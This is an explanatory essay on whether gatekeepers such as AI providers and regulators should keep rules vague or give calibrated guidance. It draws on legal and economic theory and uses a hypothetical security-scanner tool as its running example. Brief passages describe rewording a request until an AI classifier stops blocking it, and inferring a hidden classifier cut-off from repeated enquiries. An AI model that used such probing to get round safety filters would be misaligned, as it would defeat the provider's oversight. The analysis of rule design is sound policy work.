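# Deliberate ambiguity versus calibrated guidance in AI safety rules

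## What does a gatekeeper choose between when a case is borderline?

A gatekeeper is a person or body that decides whether others may do something. An AI company is a gatekeeper when it decides what customers may build on its models, and a government agency is one when it decides whether the company may release a model. The regulated parties are the people and firms whose conduct the gatekeeper judges. Most of what they want to do is clearly acceptable or clearly forbidden, but some of it is borderline, meaning that careful reviewers applying the same rules could disagree.

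A gatekeeper can handle a borderline case in two broad ways. It can use deliberate ambiguity, which means leaving the line unclear when a clearer one was available, so that people cannot work around it. Or it can tell people in advance how a case will probably be decided. This is calibrated guidance if it includes a probability that matches how often the gatekeeper allows such cases. Courts, tax authorities and economists argued over versions of this choice for decades before anyone had to write rules for AI systems, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

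### A security tool and seven answers

A hypothetical developer wants to sell a tool that uses an AI model to test websites for security flaws. Site owners pay for this kind of testing because they want to learn about flaws before criminals exploit them, but the same tests work just as well on sites whose owners never agreed to them. The model provider's usage policy bans "harmful hacking" without further detail. The developer writes to ask whether the policy allows the tool, and the provider can answer in at least seven ways.

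| Answer | What the provider might write | What the developer still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing beyond the two words in the policy | Everything, including whether silence means yes |
| General principle | "We ask whether a tool helps defenders more than attackers." | How the provider would weigh this tool |
| Worked examples | "We allowed a scanner for customers' own sites. We refused one that copied data from the sites it broke into." | Which example the tool resembles more |
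| Safe harbour (a described set of conduct that the provider promises to allow) | "If you confirm that each customer owns the site, and only report flaws, we will allow the tool." | What happens to a tool outside the description |
| Advance ruling (an answer on one particular case, before the act) | "We have read your design and will allow it as it stands." | Whether the answer survives the next change to the design |
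| Bright line | "No tool may run working attack code against a live website." | Very little |
| Probability | "It is about 70% likely that we would allow this." | Whether this tool is among the 70 or the 30 |

Unlike the safe harbour and the advance ruling, a general principle commits the provider to very little. A probability is an odd case because one refusal cannot show whether "70%" was honest, but a record of a hundred such answers could.

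A clear rule is also not necessarily a lenient one. A flat ban on security scanners would be perfectly clear, and it would put the developer out of business. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026), which compares how Australian universities' policies apply to a fixed set of cases of student AI use, finds that restrictive and permissive policies can each be clear or ambiguous. The universities all honoured an explicit ban on using AI for a task. They diverged most over students who disclosed that AI had rewritten their text or produced a paragraph of it. The study judges such policies by whether people can identify the default, who may vary it, and what follows from silence. The developer who gets no reply is badly off by that test, though less so if the provider has said somewhere that it allows whatever it does not forbid.

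### Rules, standards and the ground between

Lawyers call a command a rule if its content is fixed before anyone acts, and a standard if someone decides its content afterwards, case by case. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes the two by timing alone, as the basis for an economic account of when each is preferable. In his pollution example, a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide later which substances count.

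Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree, which depends on how much people can know beforehand, whatever the wording. If everyone expects the court to rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, the standard already works much like a rule. On this view, "harmful hacking" is a standard, and each published example makes it somewhat more like a rule. The 70% estimate also does this slightly, even though it doesn't change the policy's wording.

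A standard example of a borderline case is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imagined sign reading "no vehicles in the park". According to *The governance misspecification problem*, Hart held that the word "vehicle" has a settled core, which includes cars, and a "penumbra" of debatable things such as bicycles, toy cars and airplanes. A longer sign would settle some of these cases. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) measures how much added detail helps on r/AskReddit, a Reddit forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. It audits moderation decisions against three versions of the same rules. With the headings alone, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous. Brief descriptions and examples reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text, with its exceptions and edge cases, reduced it to 7.4%.

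One forum with unusually mature rules is weak evidence for a general figure, but the pattern is useful. Adding text removed more than half of the ambiguity, nearly all of it with the first modest addition, and some ambiguity remained. Only removable ambiguity can be deliberate, so a gatekeeper who leaves the rest in place is not hiding anything.

### Proxies, gaming and two kinds of doubt

The provider in the example cares about harm, which it cannot observe directly, so it has to rely on a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what it cares about. Some proxies are very good. Police, for example, measure the alcohol in a driver's breath because they cannot measure impairment. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately changing what the decider measures without changing the underlying quality. Suppose an insurer estimates customers' health from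 fitness trackers and food purchases. A customer who buys carrots he never eats and straps the tracker to his dog while he watches television is gaming the estimate, but one who takes up running is not, because running changes his health as well.

In the security example, the provider might require each customer to tick a box declaring that they own the website. A developer who tells customers to tick it regardless is gaming the requirement, while one who checks ownership records makes it more likely that customers do own their websites, which is what the provider cares about.

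Bambauer and Zarsky use the word "gaming" neutrally, and their definition includes students who take test-preparation courses. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, worry only about strategic behaviour that makes the proxy less informative about the decider's real goal. The difference matters for automated filters. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually by comparing a score with a cut-off. The provider might run one that scores every request for signs of hacking and blocks any that scores above 0.8. Suppose it blocks a legitimate request by mistake (a false positive), and the developer rewords the request until it passes. Bambauer and Zarsky would call this gaming. Cofone and Strandburg would count it as potentially beneficial, because the developer has corrected the filter's error.

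Regulated parties face two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Legal uncertainty is not knowing whether the gatekeeper will judge an act a violation once it sees it. For example, the developer cannot tell whether the scanner counts as "harmful hacking". Detection uncertainty is not knowing whether the gatekeeper will see the act at all. A thief who uses the model to steal passwords knows the policy forbids it but may be very unsure whether anyone reads the logs.

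Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, distinguish among uncertainty about the law, detection, the facts, and the size of the penalty. In their economic model, when worse violations are more likely to draw enforcement, legal uncertainty leaves a risk-neutral firm worse off, but uncertainty about detection does not if it comes from factors such as the inspectors' budget and is unrelated to the firm's own efforts to comply. If that is right, a provider could explain its rule in full and keep quiet about its monitoring without making honest developers worse off.

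### Four things a gatekeeper can disclose or withhold

Arguments about openness often go wrong by treating it as a single switch. The provider in the example holds four separate pieces of information:

- the text of the rule, including any internal guidance on what "harmful hacking" covers
- the exact cut-off, such as the score of 0.8 at which the classifier blocks a request
- the method of detection, such as which logs reviewers read and what prompts them to look
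- the likely outcome of this developer's case

Each can be public while another stays secret. Drivers know the speed limit but not where the police will be. A tax authority publishes the tax code but conceals how it picks returns to audit. Cofone and Strandburg relay an example from Reddit, which once published the code that ran its site except for the "vote fuzzing" component, which it kept closed so that spam programs could not exploit it. Conversely, a provider could tell the developer "yes, go ahead" without revealing the internal guidance behind the answer.

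Cofone and Strandburg conclude that disclosure "is not an all-or-nothing matter" and that the useful argument is over which information to release. They think officials and companies overstate the threat of gaming when they use it to oppose every kind of disclosure. However, disclosing one of the four items can reveal another. A developer who could ask for the likely outcome of fifty slightly different designs would soon have a fair idea of where the unpublished cut-off lies.

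### The case for each side

The argument for vagueness is that if a line is precise, bad actors will know exactly how far they can go and will stop just short of it. A related argument is that a vague rule can be fair to people who knowingly approach the line. The U.S. Supreme Court made this argument in *Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1952). Federal regulations required drivers carrying explosives or inflammable liquids to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable". Prosecutors charged a trucking company with sending carbon bisulphide through the Holland Tunnel in New York three times; on the third trip the load exploded and injured about sixty people. The company argued that nobody could know what "practicable" meant. The majority let the prosecution go ahead, reasoning that someone who "deliberately goes perilously close to an area of proscribed conduct" may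 fairly bear the risk of crossing into it. Lord Morris made the same point when he said that people who skate on thin ice can hardly expect a sign marking the spot where they will fall in.

US export controls on AI chips show what a gatekeeper fears from precise rules. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese buyers, who still found them useful for training advanced models. Nvidia broke no rule. Commerce barred the new chips a year later, and Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip around "a particular cut line" she would control it "the very next day". The episode supports fast revision about as well as it supports vagueness, since Commerce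 replaced the old line with another precise one.

The argument for clarity is that honest people can act on a clear rule and hold the gatekeeper to it. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), which arose from a demonstration outside an Illinois high school, the U.S. Supreme Court listed the harms of vague laws. They trap innocent people who had no fair warning. They leave policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries, who may apply the law arbitrarily. They also lead citizens to "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they would if the boundary were marked. The developer who drops a perfectly good security scanner because of two words in a policy is being overcautious in this way, and site owners lose a service that the provider might gladly have allowed. The Court did accept some imprecision, upholding the city's ban on noise that disturbs a school in session while admitting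 that the question was close.

Justice Jackson, dissenting in the trucking case, objected that the regulation left every route "equally open and all equally closed", so even the utmost care would not have protected the company. In the Leiden Law Blog's *Skating on thin ice* (2013), Altena-Davidsen criticizes the thin-ice metaphor because ice is naturally thin, whereas legislators write the law, and "if the legislator creates thin ice, then there will be less room for skating." The suggested remedies are an authoritative interpretation before the act or an excuse for the first person to violate the unclear law. Businesses seem to value such certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov cite an accounting firm's survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, three quarters of which said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning.

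The trucking case applies only partly to AI. The majority relied on the fact that prosecutors had to prove the company knew of a safer, practicable route or wilfully failed to look for one. That requirement makes a vague rule much less harsh. A classifier applies no such requirement, because it scores the request regardless of what the sender knew or intended.

### Where AI gatekeepers meet the choice

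The developer first encounters the problem in the provider's usage policy, the written terms on what customers may do. Some companies write much more detailed policies than others.

Automated safeguards come next. Once the tool is running, classifiers may check its requests one by one, and the model itself may refuse some of them because of principles it was trained to follow. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that government agencies can make a vague statute precise through means such as rulemaking, advisory opinions and interpretive guidance, and that current methods for aligning AI models with written principles mostly lack any equivalent. It suggests borrowing the courts' "void for vagueness" doctrine, under which judges strike down laws too unclear to guide behaviour, to remove principles that are too vague for a model to apply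 consistently.

Laws and company safety frameworks are the third place. In a safety framework, an AI company sets out how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous to release and what precautions it will take. Under a law, the provider becomes the regulated party and has the same complaint the developer had. Under its own framework, it is both gatekeeper and regulated party. The drafting problem is the same in both cases. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, imposed reporting duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a clear threshold that a company could check against its own records. Others have proposed regulating "frontier" models, but which models count as frontier changes as new ones are released.

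## What does the law of rules and standards say about when to be precise?

The economic theory of rules and standards is largely about the tradeoff between the effort of writing a precise rule and the effort of interpreting a vague one later. Someone has to choose a threshold such as 10²⁶ computing operations, and choose again when the technology advances. Writing "frontier model" instead takes almost no effort, but it leaves more work for everyone who later has to decide whether a particular model is one.

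### Who pays for precision, and when

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, because the drafter has to study the conduct in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person who wants to act has to predict what an adjudicator would say, and the adjudicator then has to work out how the standard applies. In a later summary of the argument, Kaplow says that people who can easily find out what the law requires are less likely to give up harmless activities, and less likely to go ahead with harmful ones in the mistaken belief that a penalty is remote.

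Whether a precise rule is worth writing therefore depends largely on how many similar acts it will cover. Many small dry cleaners dispose of the same fluids, and few could work out the environmental effects on their own, so it makes sense for an agency to study them once and publish the permitted methods. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the agency might write a careful rule that nobody ever needs.

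Some invented figures illustrate the calculation. Suppose the model provider from the security example can spend $55,000 on a detailed rule for website scanners or $5,000 on a one-sentence standard telling developers to scan responsibly. Under the rule, checking each new tool costs $100 in combined developer and provider staff time. Under the standard, it costs $600 because the developer has to seek advice and a reviewer has to think about the answer.

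| Number of tools | Total cost under the rule | Total cost under the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $57,000 | $17,000 |
| 100 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| 1,000 | $155,000 | $605,000 |

The rule costs an extra $50,000 to draft and saves $500 per tool, so it breaks even at 100 tools. The count should include every developer who has to work out what the policy means, not only those who end up in a dispute. Kaplow warns that many people may rely on the law even in a field with few reported cases. A provider that receives thirty enquiries a year about scanners could easily conclude that scanners are rare, when two hundred other developers have read the policy and dropped their plans.

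Rules are harder to justify when the right answer keeps changing. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) gives the example of a safety device that gets cheaper each year. A rule letting manufacturers omit it can be right one year and wrong the next, whereas a standard requiring "cost-justified" precautions is right in both. If new AI models made the scanner rule obsolete every six months, and each rewrite cost $50,000, the provider would need 100 tools every six months to justify the expense. This is a real argument for standards in AI, though not a conclusive one. Tax codes also change often, and Kaplow points out that a rule can give useful guidance until someone replaces it.

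Korobkin also qualifies the claim that standards are expensive to follow. A manufacturer that must dispose of waste "reasonably" may have to study the health risks and the neighbourhood around the landfill. But if "reasonably" is judged by what other firms in the trade do, the manufacturer can just check their practices. This works less well in a trade too new to have established practices.

A gatekeeper can also start with a standard and let its decisions gradually become rules, as courts do with precedent. Kaplow is sceptical of waiting for this, because people go without guidance in the meantime and the court that finally settles the question often knows little more than it did at the start. A single lawsuit provides only one data point, and commissioning a study would usually teach the court more. An AI provider is in a better position than a court because it may see hundreds of similar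 requests in a month. Once its reviewers have decided those cases, the provider has already done much of the work of writing a rule.

### Timing and detail are separate choices

Kaplow thinks people often confuse when a law's content is fixed with how detailed it is, and so assume that standards are subtle and rules are crude. An adjudicator applying a standard could in principle consider everything, but nobody has the time. The rules in a tax code draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a fair tax payment was.

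The provider could combine the two choices in any of four ways:

| | Little detail | Much detail |
|---|---|---|
| Content fixed before the developer acts | "No scanning of live websites" | A schedule of permitted scans by type of site, proof of ownership and speed |
| Content fixed afterwards | A reviewer asks only whether the site owner agreed | A reviewer studies the design, the customers and the logs, and weighs them all |

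Defenders of standards tend to have the bottom right-hand corner in mind, but a reviewer with a long queue is more likely to produce the result in the bottom left. Even a very thoughtful decision does little to guide a developer's conduct unless the developer could have predicted it.

Detailed rules also take effort to learn, but mostly for people who have reason to learn them. Kaplow imagines complicated rules on which routes lorries carrying hazardous substances may take. Most drivers never carry such loads and can ignore the rules, while the few who carry them regularly will learn them. Similarly, a provider could publish forty pages on security tools without burdening a customer who uses the model to write novels.

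Something labelled a rule can also work more like a standard. In Korobkin's example, a speed limit of 65 miles per hour becomes more like a standard if judges keep excusing drivers for reasons that nobody could have foreseen. The same would happen to a ban on attack code if the provider made exceptions for whichever customers complained most persuasively.

### What precise rules get wrong

The figures above apply only if the rule's answers are as good as the reviewer's. In practice a rule is usually overinclusive (it covers acts outside its purpose) or underinclusive (it misses acts it was meant to cover), and often it is both. Suppose the scanner rule gets one more tool in twenty wrong than a reviewer would, and each mistake costs $5,000. That adds $250 per tool, which halves the saving and doubles the break-even point to 200 tools. If the rule gets one more in ten wrong, the mistakes cancel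 the entire saving and it never breaks even.

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Diver (1983) breaks "precision" into three qualities. A transparent rule uses words everyone understands the same way. An accessible rule is easy to apply to a concrete situation. A congruent rule produces the results its author wanted. His example is the US rule that required airline pilots to retire at sixty, which he compares with two alternatives.

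The age limit is transparent, but it grounds safe pilots of sixty-one and lets some dangerous pilots of fifty-five keep flying. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" sounds congruent, but people will disagree about what it means. The third version, a set of tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors, might sort pilots accurately but would be very hard to use.

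Adding exceptions to a rule doesn't solve the problem, because the exceptions can also be vague or poorly matched to the rule's purpose. An exemption for pilots in "reasonably healthy" condition makes the rule vague again, while one for pilots who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in forty minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Listing the relevant factors without saying how much each one counts doesn't help much either. Many usage policies do this when they include a promise to consider "context".

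Diver also suggests measuring the three qualities by asking a sample of the rule's audience to apply it to hypothetical cases. How often they agree with one another measures transparency, how often they agree with the rule's author measures congruence, and how long they take measures accessibility. He calls these measures expensive proxies, but they would be fairly cheap for an AI company, which can put the same fifty cases to its developers and its reviewers in an afternoon.

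He then asks when each quality should take priority. Transparency matters most for harmful acts that are easy to conceal, such as unsafe transport of chemicals, because clear rules encourage people to comply without an inspector. It also matters when an agency handles many cases or relies on scattered staff whom it cannot supervise closely. Congruence matters most when mistakes are very harmful, as with executions. These recommendations can conflict. Misuse of an AI model is easy to conceal and providers must judge an enormous number of cases, both of which favour transparency, but a single wrong answer about a biological weapon could be catastrophic, which favours congruence.

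Diver expects licences to have vaguer criteria than prohibitions, because licensing decisions tend to be large and complicated, with criteria addressed mainly to officials. Deciding whether to release a powerful model fits that description. Diver expects clearer rules for driving licences, where the decisions are many and individually small. Approving scanners is more like this second kind of licensing. Kaplow adds that timing matters less for any licence, because the applicant always gets an answer before acting.

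Diver observes that rulemakers who disagree with each other tend to choose open-ended wording because it requires less agreement. Some vagueness that a gatekeeper defends as strategy may therefore reflect disagreements its staff never resolved. Diver also reports that many regulators believe vague penalties deter better than precise ones when the actual penalties are modest. He does not test this belief, and models of how uncertainty affects how careful people are support it only under certain conditions.

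### Standards invite a different kind of gaming

Kaplow concedes that uncertainty may be desirable in areas such as tax evasion, because a specific law is easier to predict and can help people get round it. But *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows how a regulated party can also manipulate a standard before it has any fixed content.

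In one model, a regulator must set a single requirement for how much capital all banks hold to absorb losses. More capital makes the banking system safer, but it costs some banks much more than others, and only the banks know their own costs. The regulator would like a high requirement if most banks can meet it cheaply and a low one if they cannot.

If the regulator uses a rule, it must guess the share of low-cost banks and announce a requirement. If it uses a standard, it tells the banks to take "due care", watches what they do, and then decides what due care means. Low-cost banks tend to raise more capital and high-cost banks tend not to, so their behaviour helps the regulator learn the share of each. The drawback is that some banks guess wrong and have to adjust.

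In one numerical example, high capital brings society a benefit of 0.5 per bank. It costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1, and any bank that changes course later pays another 0.05. The regulator thinks every possible share of low-cost banks is equally likely. Its best rule is to demand nothing extra, which yields a net benefit of zero. Under the standard, the regulator chooses the low requirement 55% of the time, and the low-cost banks then scale back. In the other 45% of cases, it chooses the high requirement, and the high-cost banks have to catch up. After adjustment costs, society still gains 0.076 per bank on average. The gain falls to 0.046 when the regulator starts with a better idea of the banks' costs, because it then has less to learn.

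That result depends on there being many small banks, none of which can influence the requirement alone. A single large bank has an incentive to hold little capital whatever its costs, because if changing course later is expensive enough, the regulator will decide that forcing a change would do more harm than good. In the example, high capital at a low-cost bank is worth a net 0.4, so the regulator would not demand more capital if the adjustment cost were above 0.4. A rule announced in advance prevents the bank from settling the content of the standard by moving first.

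AI gatekeepers face both situations. Thousands of small developers build on each large model, and a provider could learn a lot by telling them to take suitable precautions and seeing which precautions they find practical. Governments, however, deal with a handful of frontier companies. A law that requires "reasonable" safeguards from those companies gives each of them a reason to build cheaply now and argue later that rebuilding would be too expensive.

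Kotowski and colleagues' model does not show that standards are easier to game overall. It assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out rule avoidance, such as Nvidia's redesign of its chips. It also assumes that everyone knows what the regulator is trying to achieve. Firms that don't know this cannot reveal much by trying to satisfy the regulator, so the model does not support a gatekeeper that conceals its purpose as well as where it draws the line.

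### One message for the public and another for officials

So far the gatekeeper has had one text for everybody, but it could also tell the public one thing and its reviewers another. The idea goes back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who separated "Let no man steal" from the instruction to the judge to have convicted thieves hanged. He argued that these were two laws because they addressed different people and commanded different acts. He thought the second implied the first, since anyone who hears that judges have thieves hanged can work out that stealing is forbidden.

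Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, imagines the public and officials in two soundproof rooms. The public hears only "conduct rules", which tell people how to behave, and officials hear only "decision rules", which tell them how to judge. Under this condition, which he calls acoustic separation, the two sets of rules need not match.

His main example is duress, the defence that someone committed a crime only because of a threat. Lawmakers have a reason to abolish the defence, because they want people to resist threats, but they also think it cruel to punish someone for giving in where a judge might have done the same. If the public and the judges were in separate soundproof rooms, lawmakers could meet both aims by telling the public that crime is forbidden without exception and telling judges to acquit people who acted under duress.

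An AI provider could try the same thing. Its public policy would ban "harmful hacking", while its internal manual would tell reviewers to allow any scanner whose customers own the sites it scans. Criminals would see only the ban, and reviewers would let through honest developers who came up for review.

Dan-Cohen claims only that the separation is partial, because some messages are more likely to reach officials than the public. He notes in passing that people might guess the decision rules from the pattern of outcomes, even if officials never gave reasons, and he says that identifying the practice may serve as a warning as much as an endorsement. Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, objects that once a court publishes a decision recognising a defence, the defence is public and the separation is gone. Dan-Cohen answers that ordinary people do not read law reports.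 That may hold for duress, but it is a weak answer for a company whose customers compare results online and whose classifier produces new results all day.

In the scheme as Singer describes it, a legislature that wants to stop one act writes a statute vague enough to seem to cover similar acts too. People avoid those acts as well, which Dan-Cohen calls "safe-siding", and the courts quietly acquit anyone who did only a similar act. Singer thinks this describes a totalitarian regime better than it describes Anglo-American law. His example is the Soviet offence of "parasitism", whose vague wording could deter many kinds of conduct while some of the decisions interpreting it remained unpublished.

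Dan-Cohen argues that people are unlikely to complain when officials are more lenient than the public rule, since nobody feels cheated of a punishment. This applies to people who acted despite the rule, but not to those who believed it and refrained. In the provider's case, a developer who ignored the policy and built the scanner benefits from the lenient manual, while one who believed the policy has lost a business.

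### Fair notice and its critics

American courts act on this complaint when they strike down laws as void for vagueness. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma statute that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Wages varied from one employer to another, and nobody could say how far a locality extended. The Court held that people of "common intelligence must necessarily guess at" the statute's meaning.

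*City of Chicago v. Morales* (1999) shows how officials can use a vague law. A Chicago ordinance let police order a group to disperse if it appeared to include a gang member and was remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose". In three years the police issued more than 89,000 such orders and arrested more than 42,000 people. An internal police order confined enforcement to designated areas, but the city did not tell the public where they were. This was acoustic separation in practice. The Court still struck down the ordinance, observing that the internal limits would give no defence to someone arrested outside a designated area.

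When vague laws make people overcautious, lawyers call it a chilling effect. It is especially harmful when the conduct people avoid would have benefited others. Diver uses this to explain why American courts are strict towards laws on speech, since speech often benefits society more than the speaker. The same reasoning applies to security research, since site owners may lose more than the developer who abandons a scanner.

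Discretion also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Two reviewers can reach opposite decisions about identical scanners and both cite the words "harmful hacking". Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, lists factors that can influence how an official applies law to facts, including the official's competence, attitudes and susceptibility to outside influence. A developer who suspects that a larger competitor was treated more leniently has no specific wording in the rule to cite as evidence.

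Muchmore nevertheless criticizes the demand for certainty. He argues that legal uncertainty in limited areas is often desirable, that adding complexity eventually makes a law less certain, and that a steady, moderate level of uncertainty is probably better than large swings. He also suspects that many pleas for certainty are about who gets what. That suspicion is a useful warning for gatekeepers, since a company that asks for a clear line generally has a view about where it should go.

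Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic reply to the fairness objection in *Nash v. United States* (1913). Businessmen prosecuted under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, complained that they could not know in advance which restraints of trade a jury would find unreasonable. Holmes answered that the law is full of cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. A driver, for example, has to judge what counts as reckless and can be convicted if a jury later disagrees.

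Holmes set a limit to this the following year. In *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), he wrote the opinion rejecting a price-fixing law that required sellers to know what their goods would have fetched in an imaginary market under normal conditions. He said this demanded "gifts that mankind does not possess". The two cases are consistent if the test is whether people have something to base an estimate on. Drivers can rely on all the driving they have seen, but a developer facing two words in a usage policy and no published decisions is closer to the sellers in Kentucky. Calibrated guidance would give the developer more to base an estimate on without changing the policy.

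The Supreme Court has also been more tolerant of vague business regulation than of vague criminal law. One reason it gave in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) was that a business may be able to find out what a regulation means by asking the authorities. A gatekeeper can use this argument to justify a vague rule only if someone answers questions about it.

### Do private companies owe the same explanations?

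The void-for-vagueness doctrine restrains governments. An AI company that enforces a vague policy denies someone its service, which is a much milder penalty than prison, and customers can often go to a competitor. American courts have rejected attempts to treat platforms as governments. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that hosting a vast amount of public speech did not make YouTube subject to the First Amendment.

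This settles the constitutional question in the United States but doesn't answer most of the practical argument. Overcautious customers and inconsistent reviewers cause problems whoever employs the reviewers. The option of switching to a competitor also protects customers less when only a few companies offer the strongest models and their policies use similar wording.

The European Union has imposed some of these duties on private companies by law. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services to describe in their terms any restrictions they place on what users post. The description must cover their moderation policies and tools, including automated decisions, in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language". Platforms that suspend people for repeated misuse must also give examples of the facts they consider when making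 that decision.

The Act's most detailed duties begin after a moderation decision. A hosting service (one that stores content for its users) must give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes content, or suspends the account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The service must identify the facts it relied on, disclose whether it used automated means, and name the legal or contractual ground. If the ground is contractual, it must explain why the content falls under it. It must also tell the user how to appeal, and larger platforms cannot decide appeals by automated means alone. Platforms above a certain size send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission.

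None of this requires a service to publish the score at which its classifier blocks a post. The Act also exempts hosting services from giving reasons to senders of deceptive bulk advertising, out of concern that spammers would learn from the explanations. Much as Cofone and Strandburg recommend, the Act thus requires companies to disclose the rule and the reasons but lets them decide whether to disclose the exact cut-off.

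The Act clearly covers a social network that uses AI to moderate posts, but a company that sells access to a model does not obviously count as a hosting service when it refuses a request. Even where the Act applies, a service must give reasons only after it has imposed a restriction. A developer who asks a provider, before building a scanner, whether it would allow one has no right under the Act to a reply.

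## Does a vague rule make people more careful?

People usually defend a vague rule by arguing that those who cannot see the line will keep well away from it. Economists have studied this claim since the 1980s. In their models, a vague rule can make people more careful or less careful, depending mainly on how vague it is and on what happens to someone who ends up just over the line.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

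The basic model comes from *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985). It concerns people who are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff, and who must act before they know where a court will draw the line. One example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Running more trains earns more money but starts more fires.

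A vague rule weakens the railway's reason to be careful, because a lenient court may not hold it liable. But it also gives the railway a new reason to be careful. Each train it cancels slightly lowers the chance that the court will hold it liable, and a liable railway pays for all its fires, not just those from the last few trains.

Some invented figures show how the two effects compare. Suppose the railway runs the number of trains that is best for society, and the expected fire damage is $1,000 a month. One more train would earn $100 and cause $100 of damage, so society would gain nothing from it. Because the law is vague, the railway thinks it has a 60% chance of being held liable, so it expects to pay $60 for the added damage. If the extra train also raises the chance of liability by five percentage points, the railway expects to pay another 5% of the $1,000, or $50. The total of $110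 is more than the train earns, so the railway runs fewer trains than is best for society. If the chance of liability rises by only two points, the total is $80, which is less than the train earns, so the railway runs too many.

The two-point case resembles a very vague rule, under which the chance of liability hardly responds to what the railway does. In symbols, let r be the riskiness of the conduct, L(r) the harm it causes and P(r) the chance of liability. At the socially best level, r*, a small increase in risk changes the railway's expected payoff by

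[1 − P(r*)] L′(r*) − P′(r*) L(r*)

where the mark ′ means the rate at which a quantity rises with r. The first part is the added harm that the railway expects to get away with, and the second is the added risk of paying for everything. A negative total means too much care, and a positive total means too little. In the five-point case it is $40 − $50, or −$10.

The penalty for a slight violation also matters. In the figures above, a railway that slightly violates the rule pays for all the damage its fires cause. Some legal rules charge it only for the damage beyond what a lawful railway would have caused, which is close to nothing for a slight violation. Calfee and Craswell show that railways then have no reason to take extra care, and a vague rule leads only to too little care. Lawmakers can therefore correct over-compliance by lowering the penalty for slight violations, or correct carelessness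 by raising it. By the same reasoning, a vague AI policy will make developers much more cautious if the provider closes their accounts over any violation than if it only blocks the offending request.

### What a developer does as the rule gets vaguer

Raskolnikov's *Probabilistic Compliance* (2017) adapts the model to someone who wants a benefit but doesn't know how much care the law requires in return. In one example, a company can sell a business tax-free if it transfers "substantially all" of the assets. A lawyer might think that phrase most likely means 60% and be almost certain that the true figure is between 40% and 80%. The chance that the sale qualifies is therefore near zero if the company transfers less than 40% of the assets, rises steeply between 40% and 80%, and levels off near 100% above that.

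The party's expected gain is

G(x) = bF(x) − C(x)

where x is the effort the party puts into complying, b is the benefit if the gatekeeper accepts that effort, F(x) is the chance that it does, and C(x) is what the effort costs. The party pays C(x) whatever happens and chooses the x that makes G(x) as large as possible.

Suppose, for example, that the security scanner will earn its developer $100,000 if the provider allows it, and that each unit of precaution, such as checking who owns a website, costs $1,000. In thousands of dollars, b = 100 and C(x) = x. The provider will allow the scanner if the precautions reach an undisclosed threshold. The developer's best guess is 50 units, but the true threshold follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) around 50 with a spread of s, so it lies within s units of 50 about two times in three.

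The developer keeps adding precautions as long as another unit raises the chance of approval by more than one percentage point, since a point is worth $1,000 and so is a unit. This gives the following results:

| Spread (s) | Best effort | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (known line) | 50 | 100% | $50,000 |
| 5 | 60 | 98% | $37,700 |
| 10 | 67 | 95% | $28,600 |
| 20 | 74 | 88% | $14,500 |
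| 30 | 73 | 77% | $4,800 |
| 35 | 0 | 8% | $7,700 |

With a spread of 5, nearly all the possible thresholds are close to 50, so ten extra units are enough to meet almost all of them. With a spread of 20, the developer needs a much larger margin and still fails one time in eight. Effort peaks at about 74 units when the spread is about 24. At larger spreads, each extra unit meets too few of the possible thresholds to justify its cost. At a spread of 30, taking precautions beats doing nothing by less than $100, and at slightly higher spreads the developer does best by taking none.

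Moderate vagueness therefore raises effort, but heavy vagueness reduces it to zero. The last row could describe two kinds of developer. One who would have to spend money building the scanner may drop it, which is the chilling effect that worries courts. A reckless one may launch it without any safeguards and hope for the best.

The exact breaking point shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on the bell curve allowing thresholds below zero. At a spread of 30, the chance of such a threshold is 4.8%, so a developer who does nothing succeeds about one time in twenty, which is enough to make doing nothing the better choice. Raskolnikov excludes such curves from his simulations because lawyers can nearly always name some level of effort that is certain to fail. That assumption is fair for "substantially all" of a company's assets but less obviously so for "harmful hacking", where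 a developer with no precautions might honestly believe that the provider would not mind.

### More effort is not the same as more compliance

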